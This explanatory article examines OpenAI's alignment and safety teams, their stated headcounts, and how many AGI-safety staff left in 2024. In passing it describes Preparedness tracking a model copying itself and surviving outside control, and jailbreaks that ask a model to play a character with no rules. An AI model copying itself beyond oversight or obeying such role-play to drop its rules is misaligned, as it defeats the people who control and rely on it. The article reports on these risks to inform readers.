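# OpenAI's alignment and safety headcount and its 2024 contraction

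## OpenAI's safety teams and what each was for

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The company has created, merged and closed AI safety teams several times, and it seldom says how many people work on them. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, said that about half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. Whether he was right depends partly on who counts as AGI safety staff, which is hard to judge from the team names.

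Several of the teams had "alignment" in their names, which means research on making AI systems do what people intend. The main method behind ChatGPT is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Jan Leike, who joined OpenAI in early 2021 and became its head of alignment, said in a July 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that this method assumes people understand in detail what the system is doing. That assumption holds well enough when the task is to summarise an article, but it fails if an AI is doing as much research as millions of people, because nobody could read it all and the readers would miss important mistakes.

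### How the alignment team split

Leike told Filan that in 2022 OpenAI had a single alignment team with two halves. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable models, at that point mostly GPT-4. "Scalable alignment" worked on problems that did not exist yet but would come with stronger systems.

Then ChatGPT became a big product. Making it pleasant and reliable took a great deal of work on human feedback, and in Leike's view the alignment team "was never the place to do it". The practical work spread to many other teams in the company and grew into a large project. The scalable work more or less became the job of a new team called Superalignment. Leike said he and his colleagues had picked the name to stress their focus on future systems, not to belittle the other work.

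This is one leader's account, given while he was recruiting for the new team, but it is consistent with OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In it, Leike and his co-lead Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, wrote that people from the previous alignment team would join, along with researchers from elsewhere in the company. They also wrote that the new team would add to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models.

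Because of the split, a count of "alignment staff" could fall between 2022 and 2023 even if nobody resigned. Someone who tuned GPT-4 in 2022 belonged to the alignment team, but a year later the same person, doing much the same job, probably belonged to a team without "alignment" in its name.

### The division of December 2023

By the end of 2023, OpenAI had three teams for the risks of its models. Safety Systems dealt with present problems, Superalignment with future AI beyond human ability, and Preparedness with the risks in between, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that Preparedness would evaluate the most powerful models while OpenAI was still developing and introducing them.

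In a talk that month, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), Aleksander Madry, the MIT professor who led Preparedness, sorted the teams by who does the harm. He said Safety Systems was meant to stop bad people from exploiting OpenAI's own systems, Superalignment dealt with bad AIs doing bad things to people, and Preparedness dealt with bad people doing bad things with AI.

The two descriptions do not match perfectly. Preparedness also tracked "model autonomy", which includes the possibility that a model copies itself and survives outside anyone's control, and that is clearly a worry about a bad AI. The boundaries between teams were a convenient way to divide up work, and someone whose work fell near one could reasonably have been on either team.

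**Safety Systems** had the most everyday tasks of the three teams. It worked on keeping racist bias out of the models' answers, for example, and *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* also lists protecting users' privacy and preventing false information. The team was at work by December 2023 and has not been disbanded, though its place in the company has changed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), Lilian Weng led it until Johannes Heidecke took over in 2024. When Heidecke left in July 2026, the article reports, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one vice-president and made Saachi Jain interim head of Safety Systems.

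OpenAI launched **Superalignment** on 5 July 2023 with a four-year deadline and a promise of computing power. The team focused on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI chose that term over AGI to stress a much higher level of ability. The plan was to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, run it at very large scale, and have it work out how to align its more capable successors. The team first had to find out whether it could trust such a system, so it planned to use AI models to help people evaluate work too hard for them to judge alone, search models automatically for bad behaviour and signs of trouble in their inner workings, and train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests would catch them.

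One Superalignment project, led by Collin Burns, studied how well a model trained on easy problems performs on hard ones, because people will be able to check only the easier part of what a superintelligent system does. As Leike explained to Filan, the researchers took existing problem sets and defined the easy problems as those a small model got right. They then looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and moved its remaining members into wider research, as Fortune (2024) reported.

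**Preparedness** dates from October 2023, when OpenAI gave it the task of tracking, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models. OpenAI's governance team was already studying how to evaluate dangerous capabilities, as Leike had mentioned in July. Preparedness added a formal procedure, which OpenAI published in December as its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The framework defines catastrophic risks as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people.

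The team tests a model in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It tests specially adapted versions as well as the ordinary one, because a determined criminal would adapt the model too. The model gets a grade of low, medium, high or critical in each area, once before OpenAI adds safeguards and once after. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if its grades with safeguards were medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if they were high or lower.

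In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether Preparedness still exists. The newspaper reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report. On 18 August, The Next Web added OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Both sides agree that separate senior people are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI made its judgement on Astra a month after the reported closure, so the work has continued, but that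 fits either account.

The teams have also not always been separate. In May 2024 OpenAI listed separate heads of Preparedness, Safety Systems and "Alignment Science". By December 2025, when the company was looking for a new head of preparedness, the job was within Safety Systems (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Adding the Preparedness and Safety Systems headcounts together may therefore be right for 2024 but count the same people twice for 2025.

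### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Two more teams come up in the argument over OpenAI's safety staff, and neither mainly built or tested models.

AGI Readiness was a policy team that advised on how ready OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. A typical question for such a team would be whether a government could respond in time if a company announced an AI able to do most office jobs. It is unclear when the team started. OpenAI's December 2023 framework lists Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research as examples of teams that Preparedness would work with, but not AGI Readiness, so the name may be newer. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

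Mission Alignment began on 25 September 2024, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Joshua Achiam would lead it. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, it was meant to promote the company's stated mission. Its work included explaining to employees what a promise to benefit all of humanity requires of them. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, after about sixteen months, and transferred its staff to other teams.

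Superalignment ran experiments on how to control very capable AI, while Mission Alignment was concerned with whether the company kept to its purpose. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor of Superalignment, which, given the similar names, could mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI had replaced one alignment research team with another.

### Who counts as safety staff

OpenAI defines safety broadly. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes it as the practice of enabling AI's good effects by mitigating the bad ones, which could cover much of the work at any careful company. The lists its representatives give are narrower but still wide. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), written testimony to a US Senate forum, lists work on bias, false answers and misuse alongside work on catastrophic risk. In May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the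 OpenAI board's safety committee, described the company's safety groups during the court case between Elon Musk and Altman. The Verge (2026) reported that he included Safety Systems, Preparedness, an alignment team, the team that writes the rules for how models should behave, and others that carry out investigations.

Kokotajlo had a much narrower group in mind: people who work on the catastrophic risks of future, more capable AI.

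Suppose OpenAI employs an engineer called Dana, who trains a released version of ChatGPT to refuse when users ask for help with a crime. Some users get around the refusals, perhaps by asking the model to play a character with no rules, so Dana collects the prompts that worked and trains the model to refuse those too. She is clearly safety staff under the broad definition, since her job is to reduce the harm an AI product can do. The narrow definition excludes her because her model is already in use and the harm she prevents is mostly ordinary crime.

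Now suppose the dangerous requests concern biological weapons. The model is still a current one, but the risk is catastrophic and likely to grow with the next model. Careful people could disagree about whether Dana now belongs to the narrow group, and her job title wouldn't settle it.

Whole teams are also hard to classify. Superalignment and AGI Readiness clearly fit the narrow definition, while most of Safety Systems, as OpenAI described it in 2023, falls outside it. Preparedness partly fits, because it tests models that OpenAI is about to release for dangers that are mostly still to come. Despite its name, Mission Alignment does not fit either definition well. OpenAI cannot refute a critic's narrow count by citing a broad one, because both can be accurate.

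### Team size and staff retained

People who agree on a definition can still measure different things. One is team size, the number of people on a team at a given date. Another is staff retained, the number of people from an earlier group whom the company still employs. New hires count only toward team size.

If three members of a ten-person team quit the company over a year, two move to other teams inside it, and the manager hires five people, the team still has ten members. The company has retained seven of the original ten, but only five are still on the team. A spokesperson could truthfully report no change in team size while a former member reported heavy losses.

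When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, the team's headcount fell to zero, but the members it moved to other jobs within the company still counted as "retained". The reported break-up of Preparedness is a clearer example, because The Next Web wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

A team can stay the same size even after everyone who knew how the work was done has left, if the company hires fast enough. Staff retention almost inevitably falls over time because people leave every employer eventually, so a low figure means little unless one knows how much time has passed and how many people left the rest of the company over the same period. Neither measure shows what the remaining staff are working on. Kolter said at the trial that other teams now do some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do. A former Superalignment researcher would count as retained whether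 they moved to one of those teams or to work on improving ChatGPT's sales.

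## Team sizes stated by the people who ran them

Most publicly available headcounts for OpenAI's safety teams come from people who led or oversaw them. They usually mentioned a number in passing, in an interview or a farewell message, and nearly always gave the size of a team, not the number of staff retained.

### Superalignment in July 2023

Superalignment was only a few weeks old when Filan asked Leike how big it was going to be. Leike said it was "about 20-ish people right now" and would have "maybe 30 people by the end of the year". He thought it was not that likely to grow past a hundred before its four years ended in mid-2027.

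Of the three figures, only the 20 is a count. The 30 was a forecast by a manager who was hiring at the time, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have said afterwards whether the team reached it. The hundred was a rough upper limit, and OpenAI closed the team after ten months, before it could test that limit.

Leike is an excellent source for the figure of 20, because a manager with 20 staff knows all of them and he had little reason to exaggerate to possible applicants who would soon meet the team. But 20 is not a count of new staff. OpenAI had announced that people from the old alignment team would join, so many of the 20 had probably been doing similar work at the company already.

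About two weeks after Superalignment launched, Rob Wiblin, head of research at the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, asked Leike a sceptical listener's question about the net change in OpenAI's investment in alignment, counting computing power, headcount and funding. Leike replied that the computing power was a step up by a lot more than a factor of three. He didn't give a headcount, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 20.

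The low ceiling of a hundred people makes more sense given the team's plan to have AI do most of the research. Leike told Filan that he would want to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, and he spoke of getting 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much research done. If people have to do only one task in every hundred, and their time is the only limit, they can get through a hundred times as many tasks, so a team of 30 does the work of 3,000. Leike expected the team to grow mainly by adding "millions of virtual people", so the small human staff was part of the plan and doesn't show that OpenAI intended a small effort.

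People outside the team could also have contributed. Wiblin suggested that Superalignment might have extremely high computing power per staff member, since OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured. Leike said this was the wrong way to think about it, because the company had set that computing power aside for the problem and not necessarily for the team. For example, Superalignment might develop a method, and another team that was good at running things at scale might then use most of the computing power to run it. Members of that other team would be working on superintelligence alignment, at least for a while, without being among Superalignment's 20 members.

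### The "hundreds" in practical alignment

Leike gave Filan a much larger number for practical alignment, which by then was spread over many teams. He said it "involves probably more than a hundred people or even hundreds of people".

This figure is much less reliable than the 20. Leike was estimating the size of other managers' teams, and his range runs from just over one hundred to several hundred. He also had some reason to estimate generously, since Filan had just asked whether OpenAI's alignment team still existed and a large number would be reassuring.

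More importantly, he was counting people *involved* in a project, which may include people who didn't work on it full time. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era* (2024), a newsletter article. If 200 of them worked on practical alignment, that was over a quarter of the company. This is easier to believe if the 200 include engineers who mostly built other parts of ChatGPT and spent some of their time on its behaviour than if they were all full-time specialists.

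Companies often deal with this problem by counting in full-time equivalents (FTE), so 200 people who each spent a quarter of their time on practical alignment would count as 50 FTE. Leike did not say how people divided their time, so his figure can't be converted to FTE.

He told Wiblin that the work on current systems included finding ways to monitor for abuse automatically and fixing jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. Both sound a lot like the job of Safety Systems.

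### Safety Systems in November 2024

Lilian Weng, who had led Safety Systems since 2023, wrote in her November 2024 farewell message that the team had over 80 scientists, engineers, project managers and policy experts. AiNews described this as a significant increase under her leadership, but there doesn't seem to be a public figure for the team's size when she started.

"Over 80" probably means somewhere in the eighties, because a leader with 95 staff would be more likely to say "over 90" or "nearly 100". Weng gave the figure in a farewell message, where she also wrote that she was "so proud of everyone on the Safety Systems team". Someone in that mood is unlikely to leave out people on the edge of the team, which is a reason to expect that she counted members generously, but not that she gave a false number.

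Weng's count of 80 included project managers and policy experts, while Leike spoke of hiring machine learning researchers and engineers for Superalignment. The headcounts therefore don't show that Safety Systems had four times as many researchers as Superalignment.

The 80 may also include most or all of Preparedness. In July 2024 Reuters reported that Madry was moving to a new research project and that executives Joaquin Quinonero Candela and Weng would take over the team in the meantime. Weng may therefore still have been responsible for both teams when she wrote her message four months later. According to The Next Web, the work of her successor, Heidecke, covered preparedness evaluations, model alignment, and reward systems based on written rules. The last two are close to what Leike had called practical alignment.

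### Preparedness and AGI Readiness

Nobody who led Preparedness seems to have stated its size in public. Madry came closest in his December 2023 talk, about two months after OpenAI announced the team. He ended with an appeal for applicants and named two members: "Todor and Kevin are there. We need more." Other early recruiting messages also named a member or two and gave no total. The team was clearly small then, but the two names give only a minimum and don't show how many people Madry later hired.

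He also described a safety advisory group that would bring together people from Superalignment, Safety Systems, Preparedness, product and research. Its members represented their own teams, so counting the group as another safety team would count those people twice.

There is no stated size for AGI Readiness either. Miles Brundage's departure message of October 2024, which Obsolete published in full, explained where the team's members were going but not how many there were. The Economic Research team, until recently part of AGI Readiness, would move under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The remaining members would join various other teams, and Brundage was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment. AGI Readiness probably had more than three or four people, since it had a sub-team, but this is a guess.

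Rosie Campbell, a former member of the team, testified at the trial between Musk and Altman in May 2026. According to the Business Insider article *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026), she said that about half her team left OpenAI rather than take another job there. That could be three people out of six or ten out of twenty, and it is unclear whether she counted the economists, who already had somewhere to go.

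Campbell testified a year and a half after the events, and some of the dates seem muddled. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she learned at the end of 2024 that both AGI Readiness and Superalignment would close, although OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment that May. The mistake could be hers or the reporter's. Either way, "about half" is best taken as a rough recollection.

The names of the two teams are also easy to mix up. In July 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that Preparedness helped to evaluate the "artificial general intelligence readiness" of the company's models, so a headcount for "the readiness team" could mean either team.

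### Two figures from 2026

Platformer reported that OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and transferred the team's seven employees to other teams. Achiam, who led the team, became "chief futurist". The report doesn't make clear whether the seven include him, so the total could be seven or eight. This is still the most precise figure for any of the teams, though it comes from a reporter and not from a named leader. The team might have been a different size earlier.

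The other figure, about 200 people working on safety across OpenAI, comes from The Verge's report on Zico Kolter's testimony in May 2026. The report doesn't give separate numbers for the teams he listed.

Kolter oversees these teams as chair of the board's safety committee but doesn't run them. In a Fortune (2025) profile of Kolter, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of a small AI policy nonprofit, was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's role, particularly if his group "is actually able to hire staff". A committee with few staff of its own would have to rely on the company's managers for a headcount. Kolter was also testifying in a case where Musk's witnesses accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, so a broad definition of safety work suited the company, though giving a badly wrong number in court would have been risky.

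| Date | Team or group | Stated size | Source | What the number covers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Superalignment | "About 20-ish" | Leike, in Filan | Members of a new team, many probably from the old alignment team | Within a few people |
| July 2023 | Superalignment, end of 2023 | "Maybe 30" | Leike, in Filan | Expected members | Forecast, never confirmed |
| July 2023 | Superalignment, up to mid-2027 | Probably no more than 100 | Leike, in Filan | Expected members | Loose upper limit |
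| July 2023 | Practical alignment | More than 100, "or even hundreds" | Leike, in Filan | People involved, across many teams | Very rough |
| December 2023 | Preparedness | None | Madry | Two members named | No total |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | None | Brundage, in Obsolete | Destinations of the staff | No total |
| November 2024 | Safety Systems | Over 80 | Weng, in AiNews | Technical and policy staff, possibly with Preparedness | Probably within ten |
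| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment | 7 | Platformer | Employees when the team closed | Exact, or one short if the leader is extra |
| May 2026 | All safety work | About 200 | Kolter's testimony, in The Verge | Several teams together | Rounded, no breakdown |

### Why the figures must not be added

The 20, the 80 and the "hundreds" can all be true because they refer to different groups. Leike's 20 were the people working on superintelligence. Weng's 80 were in one unit, which worked mostly on making released models safe. The hundreds were everyone at the company, on any team, who helped make those models behave well.

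Adding these team sizes can count the same person more than once. A hypothetical engineer working on ChatGPT's refusals would have been one of the hundreds Leike cited in July 2023, one of the 80 in November 2024 if she was on Weng's team, and one of the 200 Kolter cited in May 2026 if she was still there. The sum would count her three times, although she held the same job throughout and was never one of the 20.

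The sum of these figures is close to the figure of about 200 from the trial only by coincidence. Superalignment's 20, the minimum of 100 for practical alignment, Weng's 80 and Mission Alignment's seven add up to 207. However, OpenAI had closed Superalignment six months before Weng gave her figure, and it created Mission Alignment more than a year after Leike gave his. The sum also counts people like Dana more than once, leaves out AGI Readiness, and either omits Preparedness or includes it in Weng's 80.

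Comparisons over time have the same problem. The 2024 figure of 80 covers one unit, while the 2023 figure of hundreds and the 2026 figure of 200 cover many teams. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI cut its safety staff sharply between 2023 and 2024, or that it more than doubled them between 2024 and 2026.

Even headcounts for Safety Systems alone may not be comparable over time. By December 2025 the unit included the head of preparedness, according to SiliconANGLE. If Weng left Preparedness out of her count of 80 and a later leader included it, the unit would appear to have grown even if it had hired no one.

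None of the leaders gave a figure for AGI safety staff, the group that Kokotajlo said had shrunk from about thirty people to about sixteen. The closest figure is Leike's 20, which is probably too low for the whole group in mid-2023 because it leaves out the governance staff who were already studying how to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

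## The claim that about half of thirty staff left

Kokotajlo's two numbers come from one interview with Fortune, which Goldman (2024) reported on 26 August in *Exodus at OpenAI*. Kokotajlo said that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on issues related to AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. He described a slow and steady exodus during 2024. He said nobody had coordinated it and that he thought people were "individually giving up".

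That last phrase is a direct quotation, but the numbers are in Goldman's paraphrase. Their wording may be hers, and small differences in wording change what the numbers measure.

Kokotajlo could not give the reasons for every resignation. He suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He also complained of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. If he was right about that, people who studied those risks had a reason to leave that most of their colleagues didn't.

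### The arithmetic

If 30 people became 16, then 14 left, and 14 out of 30 is 47%. Goldman's article accordingly says "nearly half". But both numbers came with an "about". Suppose the true starting number was anywhere from 28 to 32, and the number remaining anywhere from 15 to 17:

| | At the start | Remaining | Left | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss | 28 | 17 | 11 | 39% |
| As stated | 30 | 16 | 14 | 47% |
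| Largest loss | 32 | 15 | 17 | 53% |

So "nearly half" could mean anything from two in five to slightly over half. More than half left only if the group began with 31 or 32 people and ended with 15.

The range may be too wide, because someone making a loose estimate would more naturally say 15 than 16. Kokotajlo may have counted 14 people he knew had left and subtracted them from a rough total of 30. In that case only the total is uncertain, and the share who left is between 44% (14 of 32) and 50% (14 of 28). He might equally have listed the people who were still there.

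The starting date is also vague. Goldman wrote both "in 2024" and "in the past several months". If all thirty were at OpenAI on 1 January 2024, departures averaged nearly two a month. If the count starts in November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then took him back, the average was about one and a half.

Two published lists of departures provide a rough check on the figure of 14. *OpenAI Exodus*, a blog post from May 2024, lists seven safety researchers known to have left in the previous six months, including Kokotajlo. Goldman named ten people who had left by late August, two of whom are on the earlier list, which makes 15 people in total. Some of them may not have belonged to the group Kokotajlo had in mind, but a loss of about 14 is the right order of magnitude.

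The same post also shows how easily such a count can go wrong. Its seven departures include Kokotajlo, who worked in governance. It lists them beside Leike's figure of about 20 people on Superalignment, which could lead readers to conclude wrongly that a third of the team had left. The post does warn that nobody had a full list of the people who would have counted.

### Staff retained or team size

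Taken at face value, Kokotajlo was talking about thirty particular people and how many of them were still at OpenAI. That is a figure for staff retained, so it leaves out new hires and people who moved into AGI safety from other parts of the company. Team size depends on those arrivals as well as on the departures:

**size at end = size at start − exits − moves out + hires + moves in**

Exits are people who leave the company, and moves out are people who stay but switch to other work.

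Suppose a group starts with 30 people. Fourteen leave the company and two switch to product work, but the company hires nine researchers and three people transfer in from other teams. The group then has 30 − 14 − 2 + 9 + 3 = 26 members. It has shrunk by four people, or 13%, even though 47% of its original members have left the company.

It is not known whether OpenAI hired close to nine people for this work. Obsolete noted that the company had nearly 1,000 more employees in October 2024 than in November 2023, so it would be surprising if none of the new staff worked on AGI safety. But Kokotajlo told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized", which doesn't suggest that OpenAI was hiring many people for such work.

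Goldman's phrase "only about 16 left" could also describe the whole group as it stood in August, including new hires. Fourteen would then be the net loss, and the number of exits would be higher. With three hires and no transfers, for example, 17 people must have left for the group to go from 30 to 16. This reading is less likely, because the article opens by saying that nearly half the staff who "once focused" on these risks had left the company, which refers to specific people.

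The sixteen who remained may not all have still been working on AGI safety. Kokotajlo said that some of them had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, which doesn't rule out that others had moved to different work. For example, if four of the sixteen had gone to work on products, OpenAI would have kept 53% of the original thirty as employees but only 40% as AGI safety staff.

His figures therefore give the group's starting size and, on the most likely reading, the number of exits. They don't include the other three terms needed to work out how large the group was in August 2024.

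### What Kokotajlo was in a position to know

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, after working on its governance team, as Gizmodo also reported. He was there when the company set up Superalignment and Preparedness, and he saw the first few people leave. He didn't run any of these teams, so he had less reason than Leike or Weng to keep an exact count of their staff. Still, thirty people is few enough that someone who worked on the same problems for two years could know nearly all of them by name.

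He was an outsider for the last four months. Many of the best-known resignations, including those of Sutskever and Leike in May, came after he left. He told Goldman that he had friends still working on AGI safety at OpenAI, who presumably kept him informed, but he admitted that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes among the company's leaders.

This gap probably made him a less reliable source on how many people were doing the work in August than on how many had left. A former employee can follow departures fairly well from outside, since people tend to announce them and friends talk about them, but new hires are much harder to notice. If he meant the size of the group, his figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

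The bigger weakness is that Kokotajlo didn't name the thirty people or define who counted. Goldman explained AGI safety as "techniques" for keeping a future AGI from posing catastrophic danger. Read strictly, that would exclude a governance researcher like Kokotajlo himself. Kokotajlo's own phrase, "AGI safety and preparedness", sounds broader. One of the people Goldman named, Todor Markov, is probably the "Todor" whom Madry introduced as a member of Preparedness. So the thirty most likely came from several teams, but which staff belonged in the group is a guess, and a different definition could change the total by more than the two people either way allowed for above.

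He was also an open critic of the company and had called the race to build AGI "reckless". The week before the article appeared, he and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of AI models costing over $100 million to develop. They said OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith". The final vote was due within days, and news that safety staff were leaving OpenAI could help their side. In April 2025 he was one of twelve former employees behind a brief in Musk's lawsuit, according to NBC San Diego, and Fortune listed him among the signatories of an open letter opposing the company's restructuring.

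When Kokotajlo resigned, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage OpenAI so that he could speak freely. That put at risk shares worth at least 85% of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*; 80,000 Hours put the amount at millions of dollars. This is strong evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have miscounted. Any motive he had to criticise OpenAI isn't evidence that his number is false. A confidentiality agreement from when he joined still limited what he could say, which may be one reason he didn't name the sixteen. Another may be that some of them were his friends.

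He also volunteered that the exits were uncoordinated, that he couldn't explain them all, and that some of those who stayed were doing similar work. These details made his story less dramatic, and someone trying to do as much damage as possible would probably have left them out. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's record to Fortune without offering a different number.

Between eleven and seventeen people who had worked on AGI safety probably left OpenAI in the months before the interview. The percentage is less certain because it also depends on who was counted among the thirty.

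### How retellings changed the claim

Many readers met the figures second-hand, and several outlets changed them along the way.

The most common mistake was to apply the figures to Superalignment alone. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* reported that around 14 members of that team had quit, leaving 16, and described Kokotajlo as a former member, though he had worked in governance. OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment in May, so the team no longer existed in August. The confusion probably arose because Goldman mentioned Superalignment several times and Leike had once forecast that it would have about 30 members.

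Windows Central's *A former OpenAI researcher claims the ChatGPT maker could be on the precipice* made the same mistake and added two more. It put Superalignment's losses at "almost half" in one place and "more than half" in another, and it said Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until early 2023, a year too early. If he had left then, his account would be much less credible, because OpenAI didn't announce Superalignment until July 2023, after he would have gone.

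"More than half" appeared again in October, when Obsolete attributed it to Fortune. Obsolete correctly described the group as people focused on AGI safety but got the share wrong, since Fortune had reported "nearly half". A majority is just possible within the rounding, as the table shows.

Other reports applied Kokotajlo's estimate that about half had left to a larger group than his original thirty or so people. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* gave both of the original numbers, but it also said that around half of the company's safety researchers had left, without limiting the claim to AGI safety. Fortune broadened the claim from its own interview in a similar way. A month after the interview, Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, wrote that Kokotajlo had said half the company's "AI safety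 staff" were gone. In late October, two months after the interview, a Fortune (2024) article about Miles Brundage's resignation stated as fact that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had departed by August, without mentioning Kokotajlo.

Fourteen departures are a much smaller share of all safety staff than of Kokotajlo's thirty. Weng counted over 80 people in Safety Systems alone that November. If none of the thirty belonged to her unit, the two groups total at least 110 people, and the fourteen who left are about 13% of them. If all sixteen who stayed were among her 80, adding the fourteen who left gives 94, and the share is about 15%. These estimates are crude because they ignore hiring and any other exits from Safety Systems. But for half of all safety staff to have left, dozens more people would have had to leave than Kokotajlo described.

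In January 2025 Nolan (2025), also writing for Fortune, reported the claim carefully, naming Kokotajlo, dating his statement to August and keeping the wording "nearly half" of the staff who "once focused" on long-term risks.

### Later statements and the 2026 trial

Kokotajlo does not appear to have publicly revised his figures. They were five months old when Nolan repeated them, and more people, including Brundage, had left in the meantime.

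Saunders, Markov and Jeffrey Wu, former colleagues who could have corrected him, had all left by the time of the interview and joined him in the 2025 brief. None of them seems to have disputed the numbers, but this is weak support, because they were on his side of a public argument and had little reason to object if the number was twelve rather than fourteen.

The trial of Musk's lawsuit was a chance to test the figures under oath, but Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have testified about them. The former safety employee Musk's lawyers called was Rosie Campbell. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she appeared on the same day as a board member who had voted to fire Altman and an expert on nonprofit governance, and that all three suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. According to a trial report on the website SarkariForms, Campbell also said that Musk's own AI company, xAI,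 probably had an inferior approach.

Campbell recalls that about half of her team, AGI Readiness, left. OpenAI closed that team two months after the Fortune interview, so those exits can't be among the ones Kokotajlo had counted by August, and her recollection doesn't confirm his "nearly half".

Campbell's testimony does roughly fit Kokotajlo's account that people left because they individually gave up. Piedmont Exedra reported that members of the closed teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and decided to leave.

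It also suggests that his figure of 16 soon went out of date. Some of Campbell's colleagues may have been among the 16, since AGI Readiness worked on the kind of risk he had in mind. If six of the 16 were on that team and three of those six left, OpenAI would have retained 13 of the original 30 by the end of 2024, or 43%.

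## Named departures from 2024 to 2026

Kokotajlo never named the people who had left, but news reports and farewell posts name enough of them to test his estimate. Goldman named ten. Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato, Jeffrey Wu and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman left after them. Four more had left earlier in the year: Kokotajlo, William Saunders, and two Superalignment researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov.

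The total is 14, which matches the fall from 30 to 16 that Kokotajlo described. The match is partly luck, and nobody has said that these are the 14 people he meant. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported on 21 May that OpenAI had recently lost at least six safety researchers besides Leike and Sutskever. Adding Goldman's eight to these eight gives at least 16, so the list is missing at least two people. One of them is probably Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher who left that spring. On the other hand, Kokotajlo may not have counted Schulman among the 30, because Schulman took charge of alignment research only after Leike left.

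The table below lists the fourteen in rough order of departure, followed by four people who left after the Fortune interview. A dash means the detail is unconfirmed.

| Name | Left in 2024 | Team or role | Departure | Next employer | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Early in the year | Superalignment | Resigned | — | OpenAI put products ahead of safety |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April | Superalignment | Dismissed | His own investment firm | Alleged leak, which he disputes |
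| Pavel Izmailov | April | Superalignment | Dismissed | — | Alleged leak |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Governance | Resigned | His own research nonprofit | Lost trust in OpenAI's leaders |
| Ilya Sutskever | May | Superalignment co-lead | Resigned | His own AI company | A personal project |
| Jan Leike | May | Superalignment co-lead | Resigned | Anthropic | Safety came second to products |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | May to August | Superalignment | Resigned | Anthropic | — |
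| Collin Burns | May to August | Superalignment | Resigned | Anthropic | — |
| Jeffrey Wu | May to August | Superalignment | Resigned | — | — |
| Jonathan Uesato | May to August | — | Resigned | Anthropic | — |
| Steven Bills | May to August | — | Resigned | — | — |
| Yuri Burda | May to August | — | Resigned | — | — |
| Todor Markov | May to August | Probably Preparedness | Resigned | Anthropic | — |
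| John Schulman | August | Head of alignment research | Resigned | Anthropic | More time for alignment research |
| Miles Brundage | October | Head of AGI Readiness | Resigned | Independent policy work | Fewer limits on what he could publish |
| Lilian Weng | November | Head of Safety Systems | Resigned | Thinking Machines Lab | Wanted to try something new |
| Steven Adler | November | Safety research | Resigned | — | — |
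| Rosie Campbell | End of the year | AGI Readiness | Resigned | — | No opening for the work she wanted |

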